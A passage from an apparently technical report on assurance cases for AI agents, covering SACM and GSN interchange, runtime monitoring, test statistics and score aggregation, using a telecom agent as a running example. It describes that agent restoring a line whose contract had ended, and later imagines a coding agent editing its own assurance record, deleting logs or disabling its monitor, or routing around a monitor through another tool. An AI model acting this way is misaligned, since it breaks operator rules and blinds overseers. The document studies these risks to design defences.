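The difference in the second row could change an assessor's conclusion. Suppose a tool withdraws a claim whenever anything the claim was inferred from is marked false. If the company discovers that the billing record runs late and marks A1 as false, the tool would withdraw G1 in a file that follows OMG's draft. In a file that follows SCSC's mapping, the tool would keep G1 because A1 is only context. OMG's choice seems better here, since the argument uses A1 as a premise.

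### A round trip with the telecom argument

If the company wanted to convert its original GSN diagram to SACM and back, it would have to write its own program for the return conversion. SCSC describes the mapping as working in both directions, but its program converts only from GSN to SACM.

The diagram has nine boxes and eight links. Exporting it reduces the five "supported by" links to three: one inference from G2 and G3 to G1, and one evidence link for each solution. A program that converts the export back into a diagram can rebuild the original five links from these three. It can also recognise A1 by its status and the solutions by their evidence links.

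C1 may not be recognized as a context when the case is converted back to GSN. If it became an artifact reference, the context link identifies it as a context. If it became an axiomatic claim, the program cannot distinguish it from a justification, because J1 is also an axiomatic claim with a context link to G1. If it became an asserted claim, it looks like a goal, which GSN does not allow in that position. A person could recognize C1 by the letter C in its name, but a program would have to rely on people naming elements that way.

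So a healthy argument makes the trip with little damage. The argument that the company has after finding run b183c7f2 does much worse. In the SACM listing shown earlier, G3 is defeated, its link to the score is defeated, and the trace counts as evidence against it. To turn this into a GSN model, a program has to obey the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules for such models:

- Every claim has the status "asserted".
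- No "supported by" link can be a counter-link.
- Each text exists in only one language.
- Identifiers, notes, tagged values and implementation constraints are empty.

G3 therefore comes back as an asserted claim, with either its English sentence or its formula but not both, and the benchmark score supports it again. The GSN model has no place for evidence against a claim, so a careful converter would drop the trace that records the forbidden restoration. A careless converter would keep the link but clear the counter flag, and the trace would then support the claim it refutes. Both conversions could produce a valid file.

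That metamodel follows the 2018 edition of GSN. The 2021 edition can record challenges, and OMG's draft carries them over as counter-links, so newer tools could avoid the worst of this. They would still need to agree on how to correct mistakes in the published rules. As printed, the metamodel omits ordinary goals from the valid targets of a "supported by" link. A validator applying this rule literally would reject the links from S1 to G2 and G3, which are about the most common kind in GSN. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, and most developers would presumably work around it, but perhaps in different ways.

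### What a conforming tool has to read

Buying only tools that conform to SACM may not avoid these problems, because OMG defines five conformance points in version 2.3: for arguments, artifacts, terminology, the whole assurance case and the UML profile. A tool that meets the one for arguments must import and export argument packages but need not support evidence or terminology. In such a tool, the assessor could open G3 and see its links, but the description of the trace and the definition of "ended contract" might be missing.

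OMG calls the compliance point for the whole case mandatory, which would solve the problem if every tool met it. But OMG also presents the argument point as a way to exchange the output of existing GSN and CAE tools, so it seems to expect some of them to meet only that point. The label "supports SACM" doesn't specify which points a tool meets, so a buyer should ask.

The drafts for 2.4 add six more points, for matters such as assessments, diagrams, dates and "advanced arguments". In OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the list of issues behind the new version, Robert Martin of MITRE complains that SACM supports only inductive arguments. The step from G2 and G3 to G1 is deductive, so SACM 2.3 cannot record what kind of step it is. A 2.4 file could label the step as deductive, but only tools that meet the "advanced arguments" point would have to read the label. The draft mapping for CAE has a similar weakness,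 because it treats CAE's argument node as partly a "join", which is another of the added points.

All of these points require a tool to read and write files that fit a schema, but none requires the file it writes to match the one it read. A program could open the telecom case, discard the trace, save the rest and still meet the requirements as worded.

Exchanging a case between tools can also lose the layout of its diagram. In *SACM lacks display information for tool interchange* (2020), David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation pointed out that SACM stored no position or size for any box, so each tool has to redraw the diagram. He called this a serious weakness because people often arrange a diagram to make it easier to understand, and automatic layout doesn't always achieve this. One proposed fix was to store four numbers for each box, but OMG closed the issue as out of scope.

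The draft in OMG's *SACM View* now lets a file contain diagrams as well as the model, including a drawing of each box in SVG, a common graphics format. This is also an optional conformance point, so an assessor may still receive a rearranged diagram.

### Defects in version 2.3 and the repairs in 2.4

The 59 issues listed for version 2.4 include spelling mistakes and misplaced arrows, but some concern what the elements mean. OMG's tracker still showed them all as open in June 2026, before OMG's September beta. The task force's drafts show what it changed.

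| Defect in 2.3 | Repair in the drafts for 2.4 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A shared base class let anything connect to anything | A new base class, and types for the ends of each link | Little |
| Identifiers were too restrictive and did not match those in UML | A compulsory identifier for every element, and addresses for elements in other models | Tools have to preserve the identifiers |
| One list of statuses mixed separate ideas | Defeat, citation and missing support become separate properties | Little |
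| No defined way to cite part of an external document | Fields for the document's address and the place within it | No common way to write the place |
| No clear way to store reasoning drawn beside an inference | An inference starts from an assertion | The GSN mapping seems to conflict with this |

The most fundamental of these faults was the base class. SACM 2.3 treated artifacts, terms and claims as types of "artifact element", and Martin reported that this allowed unintended connections. For example, a validator could accept a glossary entry as a premise. The drafts restrict the ordinary links and add a separate "dependency", which can connect any two elements but serves only as explanation.

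The old identifiers were optional and, according to OMG, unique only within one model. If the phone company and its billing supplier both have a claim G3, the identifiers cannot distinguish the two claims once somebody combines the cases. Wheeler (2020), in *"ID" never defined in Annex C graphical notation*, found that the standard's diagrams referred to an "ID" that the standard did not define. OMG replaced the word with "name", but people change names and translate them.

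In the OMG drafts, an artifact can record a version, a release date, an outside document and an internal reference. Because the internal reference is plain text, "step 28", "28" and "call_28" would all be valid. A person would understand any of these, but a program would have to be set up for the format the sender uses.

Wheeler reported the last defect in the table in February 2026. A SACM diagram can show a reasoning node beside an inference, but a program could store the connection in two ways. It could store the reasoning as a source of the inference, like a premise, though the text of the specification appears to forbid this. It could also use a separate field for reasoning, but the specification doesn't define how to draw that field. Wheeler concluded that the specification alone is not enough to convert such a diagram to a file unambiguously.

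In the telecom case, one tool might store S1 as a premise alongside G2 and G3, while another might store it as a comment. If an engineer found a flaw in S1, the first tool might withdraw G1 and the second might keep it. Wheeler also checked a 2022 version of the UML profile and found that it contained none of the specification's formal rules on what a link can join. A tool built from that profile would accept links that the specification forbids, so two developers could each follow an official OMG document and produce incompatible tools.

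Wheeler recommended letting inferences start from reasoning. In OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, they start from assertions instead, but in the draft GSN mapping some start from strategies. Developers will probably need a clearer rule on where inferences can start before the final version.

### When two items are the same

Even with better identifiers, people must still decide what counts as the same item. Systems engineers have already had trouble with this in SysML 2, which can store a model as text. Han reported from NASA in September 2026, in *Textual notation cannot carry element identity*, that the text omits each element's identifier. A tool that saves a model as text and reads it back therefore cannot tell whether an element was renamed or was deleted and replaced. Developers have tried storing the identifiers in comments or separate files, but these fixes fail when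 the model passes through another tool. de Koning, in *Serious limitation of textual concrete syntax as model interchange format*, reports the same problem in KerML, the language on which SysML 2 is built. Without identifiers, software generally cannot work out what changed between two revisions.

XMI files can carry identifiers, so SACM 2.4 need not have this problem. But a box keeps its identifier even when the statement inside it changes. Suppose someone edits G3 from "After reading that a contract has ended, the agent does not restore the line" to "The agent does not restore a line whose contract has ended". The new claim is stronger and depends on the billing record being right. A gate that fully supported the old G3 would not support the new one without A1.

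An evidence file can change while still recording the same event. For example, the company might remove the customer's name from the trace of run b183c7f2 before sending it to an assessor. This changes the file's hash, so a program would treat it as a new item, although the assessor would say that it records the same run. Someone has to state how the two files are related, and a signed provenance record is a sensible place to do that.

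### Which version a claim covers

The drafts for 2.4 let a claim name its subject, so G1 could point to the manifest of one deployment. That would be clearer than making readers infer the subject from C1, as they must now. The company still has to decide whether G1 covers only the deployment it tested or whichever deployment is answering customers. The same sentence can express either meaning, and a receiving tool cannot recover the choice unless the sender recorded it.

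The meaning of a citation between cases can also change. In the earlier example, the company supported A1 by citing a claim in the billing supplier's case that the record shows an ended contract within an hour. If the supplier changes this to "within a day" but keeps the same address, a check for broken links would find nothing wrong, even though the company would now be citing a different promise from the one it relied on. An address that includes a version number would prevent this, but the two companies would have to agree to use one. They could also record the hash of the cited text, as attestations do for files.

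### What the shared words mean

The standards use some words differently. The GSN metamodel notes that an "element" in GSN is always a box, while SACM's argument elements include the links. The telecom diagram therefore has nine elements in GSN but 15, including six links, in SACM under SCSC's mapping. OMG also warns that "argument" has more than one meaning, because in CAE it means the rule connecting claims or evidence to a further claim.

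The word "evidence" causes more serious misunderstandings. In CAE, evidence can support or rebut a claim, so the trace of run b183c7f2 qualifies. A GSN solution normally appears only where it supports a goal. In SACM, the trace is an artifact that becomes evidence when it is linked to a claim. FedRAMP's proposed definition of telemetry would exclude anything that a generative model wrote. An assessor who asks for "all the evidence on G3" could therefore receive four different sets of files.

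"Agent" has a broader meaning in provenance records than in a policy about AI agents. A program that combined the two and searched for every action by an agent would return the test team's work along with the restoration at step 28. Renaming the company's term to "AI agent" solves this, but only if someone notices the clash before combining the files.

People use "robust" in different senses, so a tool cannot recover a single meaning from the word. A security tester may call an AI agent robust if it resists malicious prompts. A customer-service manager may mean that it copes with misspelled messages, and an operations engineer may mean that it keeps working when the billing system is down. The statement "The agent is robust" could be true in one of these senses and false in the other two.

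If both cases link their terms to ontologies, a program can detect that they use different definitions. Someone who knows both fields then has to decide whether the definitions are compatible. Formulas help because their logical symbols have fixed meanings, but someone still has to link "ended" in the formula for G3 to a particular field in the billing system. SACM, ontologies and formal logic work well together because SACM carries the claim, an ontology defines its terms, and logic fixes how the terms combine.

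### A test between independent tools

Neither side has much direct evidence. The 2014 and 2019 reviews of SACM did not test passing cases between tools, and OntoGSN's converter only connects one editor to one ontology. There seems to be no published test of moving a case from one maker's SACM tool to another's and back.

Such a test would be fairly cheap. The testers would need at least two tools whose makers had not worked together and a public set of cases. One tool would export a case, the second would open and save it, and the first would open the result. Comparing the files line by line would be a poor measure, since a harmless change of order would count as a failure. It would be better to ask the same questions of the case before and after:

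- Which claims depend on A1?
- Which evidence counts against G3?
- Which deployment produced the trace?
- Which claims still need support?

The cases should include refuted claims, unfinished templates, two versions of a claim's wording and citations of other models, because these are the parts most likely to lose their meaning in the exchange. Each tool should also edit something, such as the name of G3, to test whether the other tool still identifies G3 as the same element.

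There is a partial precedent in SysML. Han describes an open-source project, OpenSysML, that stores identifiers as annotations in the text. It converts a model from text to RDF, the triple-based format, and back to text that matches the original byte for byte. The project also publishes measurements of round trips with a separate model repository. OMG could ask for a similar report from anyone who claims that their tool conforms to SACM.

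## Whether monitoring can keep a claim current

Even if the telecom case opens in the assessor's editor with every element intact, it describes the agent as it was when somebody last saved the file. Since then, the company may have changed the prompt, and the agent has answered more calls and may have broken the rules on some of them. Software could compare those calls with the claims and update the case automatically. People disagree about whether it should, because somebody has to be accountable for its claims.

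*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts its approach with the traditional view, in which a static case establishes enough confidence to approve a system and its argument should seldom change afterwards. On that view, if operation forces a change, the argument was invalid to begin with. This is fair for G3, because a company that has to withdraw it after a week of real calls approved the agent on a bad argument. But the view suits a system that stays the same for years better than an AI agent whose deployment may change every week.

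### From dynamic safety cases to indicators

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the alternative, which is to connect safety monitoring to changes in the argument so that engineers keep reassessing their confidence while the system operates. Its example came from aviation. By 2018, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues) had applied the idea to software that rearranges itself when its workload changes or a component fails.

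According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), this early work did not specify how to define the monitors, link their results to the case or respond to a violation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, partly addresses this by requiring safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI compares a measured value with a threshold and ties the result to a claim. For G3, the value could be the number of times the agent restores a line after reading that its contract has ended, with a threshold of zero.

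UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count past harm, from leading ones, which count warning signs. A complaint about a wrongly restored line would be a lagging indicator, and a rise in calls the gate refuses would be a leading one. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires manufacturers to tie SPI data to the configuration that produced it, much as Huang ties evidence to a deployment.

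Ratiu and colleagues set out the argument that a company implicitly makes when it relies on SPIs. The top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life, and three claims support it:

- The SPIs cover the case well enough, and engineers manage them properly.
- The company collects and analyses violations in time.
- The company responds adequately, by updating the case, restricting operation or changing the system.

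The link between an SPI and its claim works in one direction only:

$$\text{SPI violated} \Rightarrow \text{claim false}, \qquad \text{SPI satisfied} \not\Rightarrow \text{claim true}$$

A safety performance indicator (SPI) can miss violations, so a satisfied SPI does not prove that the claim still holds. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven doubts about their own argument and propose eight "meta-SPIs" to detect when the indicators are failing. One detects an accident that no lower-level SPI predicted. Another detects new violations that arrive before engineers have analysed the previous ones. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

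A false claim low in the argument does not always make the top claim false. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example, with invented figures, of an aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network. A backup has to disengage the network when the network fails. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, and its safety performance indicator (SPI) allows two failures in ten taxi operations. The operator then delays the disengagement to get more aircraft through, and the backup fails four times in ten. This violates the SPI, but the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises only from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is in the same risk category.

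When the operator relaxes another safeguard, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000 and breaches the safety target, possibly without an accident. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which people loosen safeguards one at a time and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. This is probably the best reason to update a case from monitoring data, because a company that waits for accidents will discover the risk too late.

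### How DEIS re-evaluates a case

DEIS, the European project that built its exchange format on SACM, also designed a way to evaluate a case during operation. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* describes the process:

1. Engineers write the argument in SACM and link it to models of the system, which serve as evidence.
2. During operation, sensor data changes those models.
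3. An algorithm evaluates the case periodically and certifies it again if a model has changed.
4. The system uses the result to determine whether it is safe to operate.

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, worked through an example with two trucks. A person drives the first, and software controls the speed of the second, which follows closely to save fuel. The engineers reduce the full argument to a few logical conditions that each manufacturer can have certified in advance:

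| Conditions at the moment | What the second truck can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Communication delay below 300 ms, its own speed reading healthy, and the first truck's reported speed accurate to 2 km/h | Safe driving at a short distance |
| The same, but the first truck's speed accurate only to 4 km/h | Safe driving at a longer distance |
| Anything worse | No automated following |

If the first truck's wheel-speed sensors fail, it can guarantee only the 4 km/h accuracy, and the second truck drops back. The software only chooses among arguments that people have already approved. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, described going further, by changing the safety goals themselves at run time, as "today hardly conceivable". The truck example comes from an industrial case study, but Reich and colleagues demonstrated the engineering method and did not report a road trial.

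In the ACCESS project, Wei and colleagues similarly check every 50 milliseconds whether an underwater vehicle's obstacle readings are within the valid range, and mark part of the case as invalid if they are not. They used simulated data. Fully evaluating a collection of 5,689 model elements took 4.1 seconds, so only a small part of a large case could be checked every 50 milliseconds. As with SPIs, passing the check doesn't prove the claim, since a reading can be within range and still be wrong.

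### How AgentGuard learns a model of an AI agent

The truck engineers knew in advance which conditions mattered. An AI agent often makes up its plan as it goes, so there may be no complete plan to verify beforehand. For such agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring over checks before execution. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, presents a program that builds a model of the AI agent while it works:

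1. A monitor records the AI agent's inputs and outputs, such as model calls and tool results, and turns them into events. Each event consists of a state, an action and the state that follows.
2. A second component counts the events and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state. This produces a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions whose outcomes are uncertain.
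3. A model checker called Storm calculates the answers to questions that the developer has written as formulas, such as the maximum probability of eventually succeeding.
4. A dashboard shows the results. If one crosses a threshold, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an AI agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. AgentGuard models a run as moves between states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". If the expected number of steps to completion becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the program could stop it. This is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not report how often the predictions came true. *SafetyDrift* (2026) also models runs this way, and it did test its predictions. Its monitor typically raised the alarm three or four steps before a violation.

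The phone company could use AgentGuard's output as an SPI for G3, but it would have to define the states by hand. If no state records that a contract has ended, the model cannot represent a forbidden restoration.

A Markov decision process leaves the agent's choices open, so the maximum probability of success applies to an agent that always chooses well, and the maximum probability of a forbidden restoration to one that chooses badly. The second figure would be close to 1 even if the actual agent restored only one expired line in a thousand. Estimating how often the agent restores expired lines would require a model that includes how often it makes each choice.

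### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the company makes a weaker claim than G3 and wants 95% confidence in it: the agent breaks the expired-line rule in at most 1% of the runs where the rule applies. As in Huang's calculation, if the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299.

If it allows for one violation, it has to add the chance of seeing exactly one:

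$$0.99^{n} + n \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. The guarantee holds if the company decides on 473 runs before it starts and checks the result once.

The 95% confidence level doesn't hold if the company checks after every run and stops as soon as the results pass. Suppose the true violation rate is just above 1%, so the claim is false. The company has a 4.95% chance of passing at run 299. It also has a 2.60% chance of seeing one violation in the first 299 runs and none in the next 174, and so passing at run 473. Together, these give a risk of about 7.6% of accepting a false claim. The chance of passing at run 628 with two violations raises the risk to about 9.3%. Without a limit on the number of runs, an agent whose rate is barely above 1% would almost certainly pass eventually.

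A sequential method allows repeated checks. For example, the company could keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.998/0.99 after each run without a violation and by 0.2 after each violation. Each factor is the probability of that result at a violation rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. The company accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

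| Violations so far | Runs needed with one planned check | Runs needed when checking after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The company therefore needs 74 extra runs, in the best case, to be able to check at any time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that applies the same theorem to alarms. It compares the scores of a run's steps with those of earlier successful and failed runs, and limits how often a successful run sets off an alarm. The guarantee is somewhat weaker when developers have to estimate the comparison from past data.

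Real testing may take much longer than these figures suggest. Repeated attempts at the same task count for less than independent runs, as Huang's calculation showed. The company also has to exclude runs in which the rule doesn't apply, and it applied in only 32 of Huang's 456. At that rate, getting 299 applicable runs would take about 4,300 calls.

The count of clean runs must restart with each new model version, because the calculation assumes a single violation rate and the new version has its own. Suppose the old model completed 299 runs without a violation and the new one breaks the rule in a fifth of applicable runs. There is about a one-in-three chance that the new model completes its first five applicable runs without a violation, and a combined count would then show 304 clean runs. Denney and Pai's aircraft example has this problem. The backup worked in 60% of operations after the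 operator's change, but adding the earlier tests raises the estimate to 71%. Sharing evidence between versions needs its own argument, as in Huang's ledger.

The rate can also change without a new model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, tools, retrieval systems and refusal policies, and recommends watching the stream of results for signs of a shift.

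### Withdrawing a claim and restoring it

There are strong reasons to withdraw a claim automatically when software can check the violation exactly. If the rule checker finds a forbidden restoration, G3 is false, and software can record this immediately. It can also mark G1 as unsupported, since the argument for G1 depends on G3. If these changes had to wait for a meeting, the refuted claim would stay in the assurance case while the agent kept taking calls. A wrong withdrawal is also easier to notice than a wrong approval, because people investigate claims that have lost their support and tend not to recheck the others.

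One violation in 300 runs refutes the claim that an agent never violates a requirement, but not the claim that it does so in at most 1% of runs. Software should therefore withdraw a claim about a rate only when a statistical test gives evidence against it.

Some researchers would also let confidence recover automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Its example is a simulated car that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The software examines ten camera frames at a time, and a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Belief rises slowly while there are no violations and falls at once when one occurs. In one scenario the detector missed several cones, probably because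 something blocked the view. Belief fell and then slowly recovered, even though nobody had fixed the detector, so another badly placed row of cones could cause the same failure.

The same thing could happen to the phone company if its software restored a claim after 299 clean runs in a row. An agent that breaks the rule 2% of the time would, on average, produce such a streak by luck after about 21,000 applicable runs, and a busy service would eventually reach that number.

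A monitor may also be quiet because it has stopped working. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) confirmed 18 cases, across 11 groups of software projects, in which evidence or a detector's alarm failed to reach the part of the software that applies the policy. With automatic restoration, losing alarms this way would make a claim look better.

Automatic restoration is reasonable for the trucks because their conditions concern the present, such as whether a sensor works, and engineers have already argued that the guarantee holds whenever the conditions do. The phone company could treat "the approved gate is running" in the same way. But automatic restoration is of little use for a claim that an agent follows a rule, which depends on the agent's record over many runs. After a violation, the company either changes the agent, which creates a new deployment and a new count, or changes nothing, and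 G3 is still false.

False alarms are the main objection to automatic withdrawal. *SafetyDrift* tested a language model as a judge of AI agents' actions. The judge flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe ones. With three steps of context, it flagged 57.9% and 47.1%, respectively. If ten of the company's 1,000 daily calls contained a violation, the judge without context would flag about five of those ten and 378 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Newer models may judge better, but when violations are rare, even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms.

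If each alarm took the agent out of service, customers would wait for human staff, and the company would soon be tempted to switch the monitor off. Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when confidence stays low for a minimum period, but this also delays the response to real violations. It seems better to let exact rule checks withdraw a claim and to record a model's alarm as a defeater for someone to examine. The company could also withdraw a claim without stopping the service, for example by blocking `resume_line` while the agent continues to answer billing questions.

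### Who may write to the record

A customer-service agent with only billing tools cannot edit its assurance case, but an AI agent that writes software often could, especially if the company also uses it to maintain the case. It might mark a claim as supported, raise a threshold, delete a log entry or turn off the monitor, perhaps only because a failing check was preventing it from finishing its task. The case would then show no problem, whether or not the claim still held.

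Keeping the evaluation outside the monitored system removes most of these opportunities. Wei and colleagues assume that the case runs as a separate service, which the vehicle can consult but does not connect directly to its decision-making software. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the case to the ground system that operators already use to monitor an autonomous vehicle.

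Permissions should also reflect the difference between withdrawing a claim and restoring it. A company could divide them like this:

| Change to the record | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Add an event to the log | Recording software that the AI agent cannot control |
| Raise a doubt about a claim | Anyone, including the AI agent |
| Withdraw a claim | The rule checker or an engineer |
| Restore a claim | A named engineer, citing new evidence |
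| Change a rule or threshold | A named engineer, with a second reviewer |

Letting the AI agent raise doubts is useful because it may notice a problem the monitor misses. The agent should not be able to withdraw claims directly, since a faulty or manipulated agent could then shut down its own service. Nobody should be able to overwrite old entries, so that an assessor can see which claims the case contained on any given day.

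An AI agent with read access could learn that the monitor watches only `resume_line` and restore a line with a different tool, if one exists. The rule should therefore cover restored lines as well as calls to `resume_line`.

The company also needs to test that alarms arrive. *Monitor-Validity Failures* proposes "canary contracts", which plant test material in a changed part of the software and check whether the monitor detects it and the right decision follows. After each update, the phone company could run a test call about an expired line and confirm that the gate blocks the restoration and that the refusal is recorded.

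### What field evidence would settle

So far the evidence comes from simulations, worked examples and prototypes, which show that software can update a case but not that the updated case is more accurate. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that evaluates claims from safety performance indicators (SPIs), so that developers can respond when a claim becomes invalid. But *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* notes that little is known about whether practitioners use the methods for measuring confidence in a case.

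A useful trial would follow several live services for perhaps a year. In some, software would withdraw claims and a person would have to restore them. In others, software would do both, and in the rest, people would do both. Independent assessors would examine claims at random times, without knowing their recorded status, and decide whether the evidence supported them. These checks would have to include periods without alarms, because checking only after alarms would not reveal the violations that the monitors missed.

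The trial should measure how long a false claim stays in the case, how many withdrawals are mistaken, and how often a restored claim fails again. It should also record the staff time spent on alarms and the service lost to them. If claims restored by software failed no more often than claims restored by people, the objection to automatic restoration would be much weaker. If people took weeks to withdraw claims that software withdrew correctly within minutes, leaving that step to people would be hard to defend.

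## Whether many results add up to a claim about the whole system

Each claim in the telecom case covers only one rule, test or component, even if every claim is current. The manager who decides whether the agent may answer calls needs one conclusion about the whole service. Software can combine the results almost instantly once they share a format, but people disagree about whether the combined figure means anything.

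The best argument for combining results openly is that somebody combines them anyway. A manager who reads forty test reports and approves a release has used some rule that nobody else can inspect. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example in favour of stating confidence as a number and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which a number might have prevented. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

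### Rules for combining scores

The Composable Assurance Framework, which Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, published in 2026, puts each result in a record called a Formal Safety Assertion. Zhao's example is a model that classifies photographs:

```
PropertyID    Robustness.Adv.L2
Description   Robustness against L2-norm adversarial attacks
Metric        Accuracy under AutoAttack (epsilon = 0.5)
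Value         0.85
Evidence      Hash of the model; address of the test log
Context       ResNet50 model, CIFAR-10 images, PyTorch 2.0
```

The model classified 85% of the images correctly after an attack program had altered them slightly. Like an attestation, the record uses a hash to identify the item it describes. Zhao adds rules for calculating new assertions from old ones:

- Propagation applies when a process turns one item into another. A dataset may contain no personal information, which is a yes-or-no property, but a model trained on data can memorise it. The rule therefore replaces the yes with a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data.
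- Aggregation applies when developers join several parts, such as two models or two datasets.
- Dependency makes one property valid only if others are. For example, a chatbot counts as truthful only if its data is accurate and it retrieves the right documents.

The dependency rule is weaker than it looks. Zhao writes it as an implication:

$$\text{truthful} \Rightarrow \text{data accurate} \wedge \text{retrieval good}$$

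This means that a truthful chatbot needs both properties, but having both doesn't guarantee that it is truthful, because the language model could still misstate an accurate document. Yet Zhao's deployment check appears to accept the chatbot as truthful once software has verified both properties.

Zhao's case study follows such a chatbot through an update. Its 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates a score for the merged collection:

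$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

Nobody measures the merged collection. After release, a monitor checks 1,000 live answers at a time. The error rate starts at 2% and reaches 5% some weeks later. The policy requires the software to alert engineers at 3% and restore the previous version above 4%, so it does both.

Zhao calls this a proof of concept and does not compare any calculated score with a measured one. The average is right for the share of accurate documents, as long as no new document makes an old one out of date, but it may be wrong for the answers. If half of the questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers would be 0.875. In the case study, 8% of the knowledge base is inaccurate while only 2% of the answers are wrong at first, so the score for the part is a poor guide to the whole. Restoring the old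 version may not help either. Zhao's likely explanation for the rise is that customers began asking about topics the documents cover poorly, and the old version presumably covers them no better.

### Two models that score 0.8 and 0.6

Zhao illustrates aggregation with two models that vote, one with a robustness score of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the pair the lower score.

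A simple check, which is not in Zhao's paper, shows that this is not always conservative. Take 100 test inputs, of which one model gets 20 wrong and the other 40. If they never fail on the same input, at least one of them fails on 60, and both are right on only 40. The result depends on how the pair reaches its answer and how much the failures overlap:

| The pair is right when | Lowest score | Score if failures are independent | Highest score |
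|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| A model picked at random is right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Either model is right | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

If both models have to be right, 0.6 is the best score the pair could get. This would apply to the phone company if one model read the contract's end date from a scanned letter and another applied the policy to that date. Zhao allows developers to define other rules, but software cannot pick the right one from the two scores, so somebody has to record how the parts work together.

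### Many requirements on one agent

The same arithmetic applies when one agent has to meet several requirements. Whatever the overlap between violations, the chance of breaking at least one rule is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

$$\Pr(V_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_k) \le \Pr(V_1) + \dots + \Pr(V_k)$$

Suppose the company has shown that its agent breaks each of Huang's twenty rules in at most 1% of calls. By the union bound, the chance that a call breaks at least one rule is then at most 20%. With each rate at exactly 1%, the chance would be about 18% if the violations were independent and 1% if the same calls broke every rule. All twenty results must also concern the same deployment, because evidence in Huang's ledger cannot be moved between deployments.

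To promise at most 1% overall in this way, the company would need a limit of 0.05% for each rule. At 95% confidence, that takes 5,990 independent runs without a violation. But each of the twenty limits would have a 5% risk of error, and those risks add up too. Keeping the total risk of error to 5% requires 99.75% confidence in each limit, which takes 11,980 such runs.

If the company can check every rule on the same runs, it needs much less testing. It can count the runs that break any rule, and the 299 independent clean runs calculated earlier would then support the 1% promise directly. So a company that keeps full traces can often avoid combining scores. The union bound is useful when the results come from separate tests that nobody can run together.

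### TAIP

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, want AI assurance to work more like cybersecurity, where companies monitor their defences continuously. Their method has four steps:

1. Managers state a claim. Staff break it into objectives and risks, and give each part a weight and a minimum score.
2. Staff link each risk to tests. Whatever tool runs a test, each result becomes a success or a failure.
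3. Software calculates each test's success rate, then takes weighted averages up the tree. Each part passes if it reaches its minimum.
4. The score at the top becomes a green, amber or red status.

The same procedure can combine claims into a profile of a system, systems into a profile of a company, and companies into an overview for regulators. Lupo and colleagues compare this to a supermarket bill, which reduces many different items to one total. The items on a bill can be added because they are all priced in the same currency, whereas in TAIP how much a labelled file counts relative to a resisted attack depends only on weights that somebody chose.

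Their worked example is a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an AI agent called PolicyHelper. An Australian government guardrail asks organisations to protect AI systems and manage their data. The firm's board turns this into the claim that both products "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". Seven tests support it:

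| Branch | Test | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (60%) | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| | Copilot may not summarise sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| | The log records every interaction | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| | Staff cannot send data to unapproved AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| User interaction (40%) | The agent resists simulated attacks | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | Protection against abusive prompts is on | 0.30 | 0.80 |
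| | Only approved users and devices have access | 0.20 | 0.90 |

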